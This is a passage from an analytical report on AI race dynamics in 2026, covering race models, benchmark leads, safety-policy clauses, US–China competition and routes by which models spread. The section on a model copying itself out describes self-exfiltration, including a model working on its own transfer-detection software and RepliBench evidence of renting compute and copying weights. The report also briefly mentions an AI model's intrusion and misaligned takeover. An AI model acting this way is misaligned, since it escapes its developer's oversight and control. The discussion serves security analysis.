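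The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying if the developer does not. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, at first thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere. That made sense if holding back would have removed the risk, but holding back would have removed much less of it if Germany had been certain to build a bomb anyway.

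*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for a rival that might hold back. Two countries each choose once between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates reaches AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, each country can expect the following payoffs.

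| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the normal pace | 50 | 20 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 50 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both payoffs and cancels, and accelerating is better by 30. This is the situation that Tan describes. But if the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating gains 30 and costs c. When c is below 30, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 30, a country whose rival holds back does best to hold back too. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

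c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Mutual acceleration also remains stable, so a large c makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 30/c. It needs to be more than 75 per cent confident if c is 40, but only more than 10 per cent confident if c is 300. A larger disaster therefore gives a country more reason to hold back, unless it is certain its rival will race.

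Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mainly about the situation states are in. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race has already begun, while Abraham and colleagues ask whether the race has to continue. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think cooperation is achievable, and call the race to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

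The risk of disaster at which restraint becomes stable depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that a 10 per cent risk is enough if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. A country that built superintelligence while its rival paused would then have a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 9, so it would gain nothing on average. How much a country would hate to lose the race does not affect this figure, because a rival that has paused cannot win, but it does affect how much the country has to trust its rival before it pauses.

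Restraint is harder when AGI seems close. Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If c is 20, accelerating against a restrained rival brings a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. Restraint can still be stable if countries earn enough extra in the meantime by keeping to the normal pace. The extra earnings need to be only about 1 per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but more than 10 if the chance is 50 per cent.

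### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now, or test it for one period and then decide. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system costs the firm L in liability, and the firm then withdraws it. If both firms release, each takes half the profit or bears half the liability. Testing catches some unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one. If one firm releases a safe system first and its rival enters later, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half.

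Suppose that testing is perfect, L is 1, and the two systems have the same faults, with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases early alone loses 0.1 on average in the first period and learns nothing that a test would not have shown. Together, the firms would earn most if both tested first. But if k is 0.75, the advantage of going first is worth 0.11, so both release early. If k is 0.7, the advantage is worth 0.09, and neither firm would release early alone. Each would do so if it expected the other to, however, because they would share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. If k is 0.6, both firms wait.

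Firms are more likely to rush when their technology is similar. If the two systems' faults were unrelated, a k of 0.75 would be worth only about 0.05, because a firm with a safe system would less often face a rival whose system was also safe.

When testing is unreliable, the firms may wait too long instead. Suppose a system has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, k is 0.55, and the firms' systems still have the same faults. If both firms test first, each expects to earn about 0.07. If only one releases early, it expects 0.02, while its rival expects 0.18 because it can learn from the release whether the technology is safe. Neither firm therefore releases early, even though their combined expected earnings would be 0.20 if one did, compared with 0.14 if both test first.

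This delay is longer than would maximize the firms' combined profits, but not necessarily longer than is best for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, the planner usually wants nobody to release early either. They also assume that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm. Firms might well wait to see whether a rival's system gives bad medical advice, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. The argument that firms will delay too long is therefore much weaker for the disasters that concern Tan.

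Choi and colleagues also show why a planner may want to deploy sooner than a firm does. Suppose customers gain C for every 1 the firm earns. For a firm without rivals, the right liability is the total harm divided by 1 + C. If C is 4, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm, because it receives only a fifth of the benefit. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would release too late. The same rule gives Tan's liability of 2D, the combined loss of both states, when C is 0 and nobody outside the race benefits.

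### Why the models disagree

In Qi's model, firms never wait to learn from each other, because everyone knows in advance how quality will rise. The harm falls entirely on other people, so even a firm without a rival would be no more careful if the disaster were worse. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms may rush or delay, because they are uncertain whether a shared technology is safe and they bear at least part of the harm.

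Qi's own example weakens two of Qi's conclusions, that both firms release at 0.38 and that the arrival of four leading AI models within two weeks in November 2025 confirms this. In the example, a firm that released at the same moment as its rival would earn about 0.15, compared with 0.21 if it followed at 2.40. One firm should therefore go first and the other should wait, so their releases should not cluster.

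Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period makes systems worse if firms have to stop improving them during the wait, because firms would finish them sooner to compensate. This does not follow from the equations. The delay reduces the value of going first and of coming second by the same proportion, so firms have no reason to finish sooner and would release the same system later.

The models also differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In Qi's example, adding a third firm brings the first release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17, because the later firms have to split the remaining 30 per cent of the market, so second place is worth less. Polborn finds that two competitors can be the most dangerous number. In that model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning but may cause a catastrophe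 for everyone. With more players, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins, which makes players more careful as long as they all value victory less than avoiding the catastrophe. Whether an extra competitor increases the danger therefore depends on whether it mainly makes losing worse or makes a small advantage less decisive.

In Polborn's model, the loosest restrictions that anyone chooses determine the risk for everyone. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals is less likely to win and no safer, so it loosens them, which is the cancellation effect again. But a player that loosens its restrictions further than all the others raises the risk for itself too, so the size of the catastrophe holds it back. Everyone ends up with the same restrictions. How tight these can be depends only on the player that values victory most, so making only the other players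 more cautious would change nothing.

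## How strong is the pressure on the leading developers in 2026?

The race models predict that a leader will cut back on safety when a rival is close behind. In late 2026 the leading American AI companies were very close by public measures, and their safety policies have allowed them to weaken safeguards if a rival moves first. There is less evidence that competition has shortened their testing, and that evidence is older.

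### The top of the rankings

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a score called the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Anthropic's newest model first with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second about a week later with 62, five points above its predecessor (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon followed within a day with 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The table adds two leading Chinese models from the October tests.

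| Model | Developer | Date of release or test (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 18 November | 61 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 27 October | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 27 October | 32 |

The lead changed twice in two weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October with a score of 58, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it a day later, and Anthropic retook the lead with Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

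Anthropic's three-point lead over OpenAI can be converted into time using OpenAI's recent rate of improvement. Artificial Analysis had tested GPT-6 Astra by 4 September, so OpenAI took at least ten weeks to gain the five points between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, it would need at least six weeks to gain three more. This is a crude estimate, because companies improve in jumps, and one that looks far behind may have a new model nearly ready. Before the end of September, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller "Flash" class. It then released one that scored 23 points more than its predecessor and matched OpenAI's best, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports.

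Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, but it scored only one point more than Carbon, and a small update may need less testing than a big one. Prices are a clearer sign of competition. OpenAI cut the price of its top model by 20 per cent, to $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a cut to the same prices.

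Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few companies in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Dario Amodei, chief executive of one of them, Anthropic, conceded in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

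Two months later, Anthropic released a model five points above the best score of late October. The race models would predict roughly this from companies that would all prefer a slower pace but cannot rely on each other to keep to it. The release would also make sense if the essay was mainly public relations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and some voluntary steps by Anthropic, which fits the first reading a little better. Karpf objects that the company asking for a slower race is winning it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, so the company's sincerity is hard to judge from the proposal alone.

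### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI differ widely, even over the same few months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at about 3 per cent. Later that month, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, and the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12.

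The "open-weight" model in that comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best model that people could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. So the best Chinese systems are currently different from the best freely available ones, and the freely available ones matter for who can run a model without supervision.

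The gap in July was much smaller on an older version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) puts Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 57, four points behind the leading Claude Opus 5 and one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. By that measure, Moonshot was less than one model generation behind Anthropic.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Nine months is the upper end of a forecast, not an estimate of the current gap. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "some months".

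### Why scores are a poor measure of a lead

A change of tests can open a gap between two models without either company doing anything. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the old index, but after the tests changed in October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, a gap of seven points.

One reason is the difficulty of the tests. Two models that can do nearly everything in a test both score near the top, and a harder test separates them. Another is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, whereas 60 per cent of the new index rests on tests with private questions or answers. Both changes happened at once, so the index cannot show how much each contributed. Percentage gaps are also hard to compare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that American leads do not last, because the performance gap with China fell from nine to two per cent in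 thirteen months. Bloomberg Intelligence's average gap for the year to mid-2026 is several times larger than two per cent. Both figures may be accurate because they may measure different things, but that makes either one an unreliable basis for policy.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at about ten times the cost per task. That 23-point difference is far larger than the gap between the three leading companies. Fable 5.2 ranks first but costs $26.54 per task, compared with $6.44 for Gemini 4 Neon, so Neon would be the better product for many customers.

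It isn't clear that there is a single leader. In October six models came first in at least one of the nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro won a test of work in a computer terminal. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, but they find it bad at software engineering. A company could lead overall but trail in the ability that worries its rivals most. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies use unreleased models internally as well.

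In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a forum post from December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation of American models. Progress that depends on the United States should slow when American progress slows, so a leading American company that spends two months on safety work might lose less than two months of its lead. How much less depends on how much of China's progress comes from each source, which nobody outside the Chinese companies knows well.

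All this makes the race models harder to apply. In the version of the 2013 model where everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader's safety depends directly on the size of its lead. Public rankings make the real race more like that version, since a new model often has a score on the day it comes out. But a company deciding how much testing to do needs to know what its rivals will release next month, and it can mostly only guess.

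### What the safety policies say about rivals

The leading companies publish policies on which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. These policies have contained explicit exceptions for competition.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It recommends its measures to the whole industry and says Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations do the same.

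The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is close to the cancellation effect. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, the danger exists whatever OpenAI does, so holding back would lose OpenAI customers and protect few people. This reasoning is sensible for a single well-defined ability, such as help with a particular kind of cyberattack, but weaker where each extra system adds its own risk, as when each might be misaligned in its own way. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and has a strong commercial reason to conclude that they are not. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall, at least while only one company is using the clause. If several used it, that limit could drop a step at a time.

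In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is the dilemma Karnofsky calls the deployment problem. *Time* magazine reported that the new policy still promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that they were ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is arguably met, since Fable 5.2 is at the top of the index, but the second depends entirely on the leaders' judgement.

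On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision. Within a week they counted more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories do not all want the same thing from Anthropic, but their signatures show that they distrust it. Such distrust is itself harmful in a race, because a promise to slow down calms rivals only if they believe it.

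### Testing and restraint

A company whose policy permits weaker safeguards may not have weakened them. The most specific reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI, and they predate the models of 2026. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a forthcoming model, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. That person said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

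A week of automated testing may cover more ground than a month of testing by hand. But automated tests check for problems somebody has already thought of, and a fault that took two months to find is a reason to want time as well as a large number of tests. Release dates from autumn 2026 don't show whether testing has since got shorter, because they don't show when it began.

There is also evidence of restraint. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it through verification programmes. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, confirms this restriction and mentions that earlier Fable and Mythos models had been pulled because of government directives, so not all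 of the caution has been voluntary.

Anthropic loses some sales by restricting Mythos, but the restriction doesn't slow it down much because it can sell the same underlying model to everyone else on the same day. The race models therefore fit this kind of precaution poorly.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They had informed the US government and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research. The two companies were three points apart on the index, yet they agreed on how to handle dangerous results that either could have published for prestige. Rivals can evidently cooperate when the danger is concrete and they lose little by staying silent.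 Neither condition is likely to hold when a company is deciding whether to delay a flagship model.

### Rehearsing the race

Nobody can rerun the real race, so some researchers have studied it through role-playing games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total.

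In the standard design, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out the combined results. A team divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which determines which discoveries lead to which applications. It can also take almost any policy action the players think of, but no more than two, so that attention is scarce. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

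The facilitators found that racing tended to destabilise the game and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments'. Cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

These findings are useful hints about where plans break down, and the fragile agreements matter especially to anyone who hopes a treaty would end the race. But they are weak evidence of how often plans break down in these ways. They come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, who described patterns they remembered. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also helped design the game, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so we should expect players to come away thinking that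 races are dangerous. Most importantly, the rules put the teams in something like a race from the start, so the game can suggest how people behave in a race but not whether the real companies and states are in one.

### Are the United States and China racing at all?

That last question is disputed. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines a race strictly. A state is racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. A race also needs a finishing line, which they take to be a decisive advantage. On this view, countries that compete to sell AI or to get richer from it are not racing, just as there is no race to have the largest GDP.

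By that standard, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to AGI is under way, though they accept that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. The same year, OpenAI warned the government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that such language is often used to argue against regulation, which gives companies a reason to talk about a race whether or not one exists.

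The evidence on Chinese developers is mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American developers push performance as far as their plentiful chips allow, while Chinese developers take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. This might be because the Chinese companies want something other than AGI as fast as possible, or equally because they cannot get enough chips.

The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, requires four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or will race. Supporters add that racing would bring the benefits of AGI earlier, and that slowing down may not help safety much because researchers learn how to align powerful systems by working on them. The result looks like a prisoner's dilemma.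 In the paper's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing alone is worth less than 4. Racing makes several separate disasters more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI, a war started to stop a rival from reaching AGI, and a gradual loss of human control even though each system does what its users want. The winner would suffer from these too, and winning may not bring domination. If the payoff for racing alone drops below 3, a country does better to hold back as long as the other does, as in the situation Abraham and colleagues describe when c is large enough. Racing might still make sense against an opponent certain to race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that certainty implausible and think deterrence and offers of cooperation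 can change an opponent's behavior.

The argument is strongest on that last point, because assuming that the rival's behaviour is fixed makes the race look inevitable. Its claim that racing raises the risk is weaker, because it rests partly on the formal models, including the one from 2013, and their results change with their assumptions. Someone who believes that safety research advances only at the frontier could accept the whole structure of the argument and still put the value of racing alone above 3.

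The dispute may matter less than it seems for how the companies behave in 2026. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, which are a few points behind and subject to the same government. The Chinese developers are further behind on the newest tests. So most of the immediate pressure on the leader appears to come from inside the United States, and it would exist even if China had no interest in AGI. China matters more to whether the American companies could slow down together without losing their lead, which depends on how much of its progress China makes on its own.

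## How could a powerful model spread beyond its developer's control?

A rival can learn from a model without having a copy of it, and some of China's progress may come from American models in this way. A model can also spread in ways that give the recipient a full copy. What the developer can do afterwards depends on how the model spread.

| Route | What spreads | What the recipient needs | Can the developer undo it? |
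|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A full copy | Enough computing power to run the model | Only by finding every copy |
| A model copying itself out | A full copy with no owner | Computers that the model can get access to | Only by finding every copy |
| Leaked research methods | Know-how | Researchers, data and computing power for training | No, though methods go out of date |
| Distillation | Part of the ability | Many of the model's answers, and another model to train on them | It can cut off access but cannot reach the new model |
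| Open-weight release | A full copy for anyone | Enough computing power to run the model | No |

### Stolen weights

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone who steals the weights skips the most expensive part. The thief also avoids safeguards that the developer runs outside the model, such as filters that screen users' requests and staff who ban suspicious accounts. Other safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, but anyone who has the weights can remove these with further training.

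No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of its current weights, and the known leaks involve lesser models. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks seem to have come from people who already had a copy, not from break-ins. The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading developer is only mildly reassuring, because a spy has reason to stay quiet and the victim may not notice.

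News reports sometimes blur the difference between stealing a model's weights and distilling the model. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April White House memorandum on foreign groups extracting American models. According to the memorandum, these groups cannot reproduce the models' full capabilities. Anyone with the weights could do so, which makes the memorandum evidence of distillation rather than stolen weights.

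In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report that is still the usual standard for judging how well developers protect their model weights. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations.

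The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess. If it is about right, the leading developers can probably keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined state. States also have the most to gain from stealing a leading model. Level 5 takes years to reach because it affects how a company builds its data centres and where it buys its hardware. A company that starts only when its models become dangerous will therefore have dangerous models for years without that level of protection.

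### A model that copies itself out

A misaligned model with access to its own weights could send a copy outside the company. The copy would need computers to run on and probably money to pay for them. Many defences against human thieves would also work against the model. For example, the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a developer can watch for transfers of that size. But the model may already be working inside the company, perhaps on the software meant to detect such transfers.

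In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills a model would need to spread beyond its developer's control. The best models at the time could often rent computing power and copy model weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with the identity checks that some providers require. Models have improved a lot since then, so the results are weak evidence of what today's models would fail at. Passing separate tests is also easier than completing every step in sequence while a security team is looking for the model.

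An escaped copy of a model would still depend on machines that someone owns, and the owner could switch them off after discovering it. An open-weight model could spread without escaping, since anyone could download it and leave it running.

### Leaked research methods

A rival can also catch up by learning how the leader builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on securing weights to these methods. It identifies 44 kinds of attack and defines five security levels similar to those for weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, as the full RAND report points out, but its methods are also in documents, conversations and employees' memories. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal a method.

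In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an intruder had read OpenAI employees' discussions on an internal forum in 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, with each employee learning only what the job requires. Its lower levels are close to what well-run companies already do. Protecting methods against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A company in a close race would be reluctant to accept these measures, because researchers who can't talk freely work more slowly. Those researchers would also find it harder to notice safety problems in each other's work.

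Leaked methods are less immediately dangerous than leaked weights, because the recipient still has to train a model. But they may help for longer, because a better training method can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards, while the leader will soon improve on the stolen weights. Gan found that companies would slow down if all of them published their findings immediately. A leak does not have this effect, because the recipient shares nothing in return and can still hope to get ahead.

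### Distillation

When a developer distils another company's model, the most valuable answers to train on are those that include the original model's reasoning. Many developers therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

Distillation is common and usually legitimate. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Academic researchers often distil companies' models too. American developers object to a competitor doing this in secret, on a large scale and against their terms of use.

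In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. The operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges (a request and Claude's reply) over 45 days. Anthropic published further figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

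| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reported in February | Over 16 million | Not known |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

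The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. But the later figure includes more than 120 million exchanges that were not in the letter. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic found more of it.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which has the only complete records of who uses Claude and a commercial interest in persuading the government to act against its competitors. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability spread, though Anthropic reports that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected significantly improved a model's reasoning and coding.

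According to Anthropic, Moonshot also used some of the traffic to serve its own customers, secretly forwarding their requests to Claude and passing off the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days. People who judged Kimi by its answers at the time may sometimes have been judging Claude's. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese army, wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it was unknowingly serving a customer there.

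The US government made similar accusations in September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that was four points behind the leader in July.

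Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot would not have needed to deceive anyone to distil it. These problems do not undermine the general accusation, which matches what the American developers report, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which company copied which model.

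China's foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued mainly that distillation is a normal and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves. This defends the practice more than it denies that it took place. The ministry also offered to discuss AI risks with the US.

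It is still unclear how much distillation helps. The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate how many months it saves. A distilled model usually lacks some of the original's abilities, and its developer still needs chips and skilled researchers. Anthropic warns that the original's safeguards do not carry over, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either.

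Once a distilled model exists, the developer of the original can only try to stop its own model from being used to improve the copy, and even that is difficult. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. The agencies recommend that developers share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. The law offers little help so far. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US can stop the practice.

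If a company distils a closed model into its own model and then publishes that model's weights, some of the closed model's abilities become available to everyone.

### The case for publishing weights

Many developers publish weights deliberately, for good reasons. Researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways they can't examine a closed one. Companies can adapt it, run it cheaply and keep their data to themselves. Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few suppliers.

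That dependence became obvious on 12 June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter. The restrictions lasted 18 days. A hospital or power company that relied on either model would have had to manage without it, but nobody could have taken away an open-weight model running on its own computers.

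Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, reportedly used GLM-5.2 to contain an intrusion by an OpenAI model. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai, one of the companies that the US agencies accused two months later. A defender who has a model's weights can use the model to examine an attack without sending confidential records to another company or risking that a filter will mistake the work for hacking and block it.

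Attackers can download the same model, so one success does not show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Supporters of openness can reply that criminals get hold of closed models anyway. In one case from Anthropic, a hacker used a victim's stolen access key to run attacks with Claude for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually noticed and stopped the attacks. If the hacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer could have seen or stopped them.

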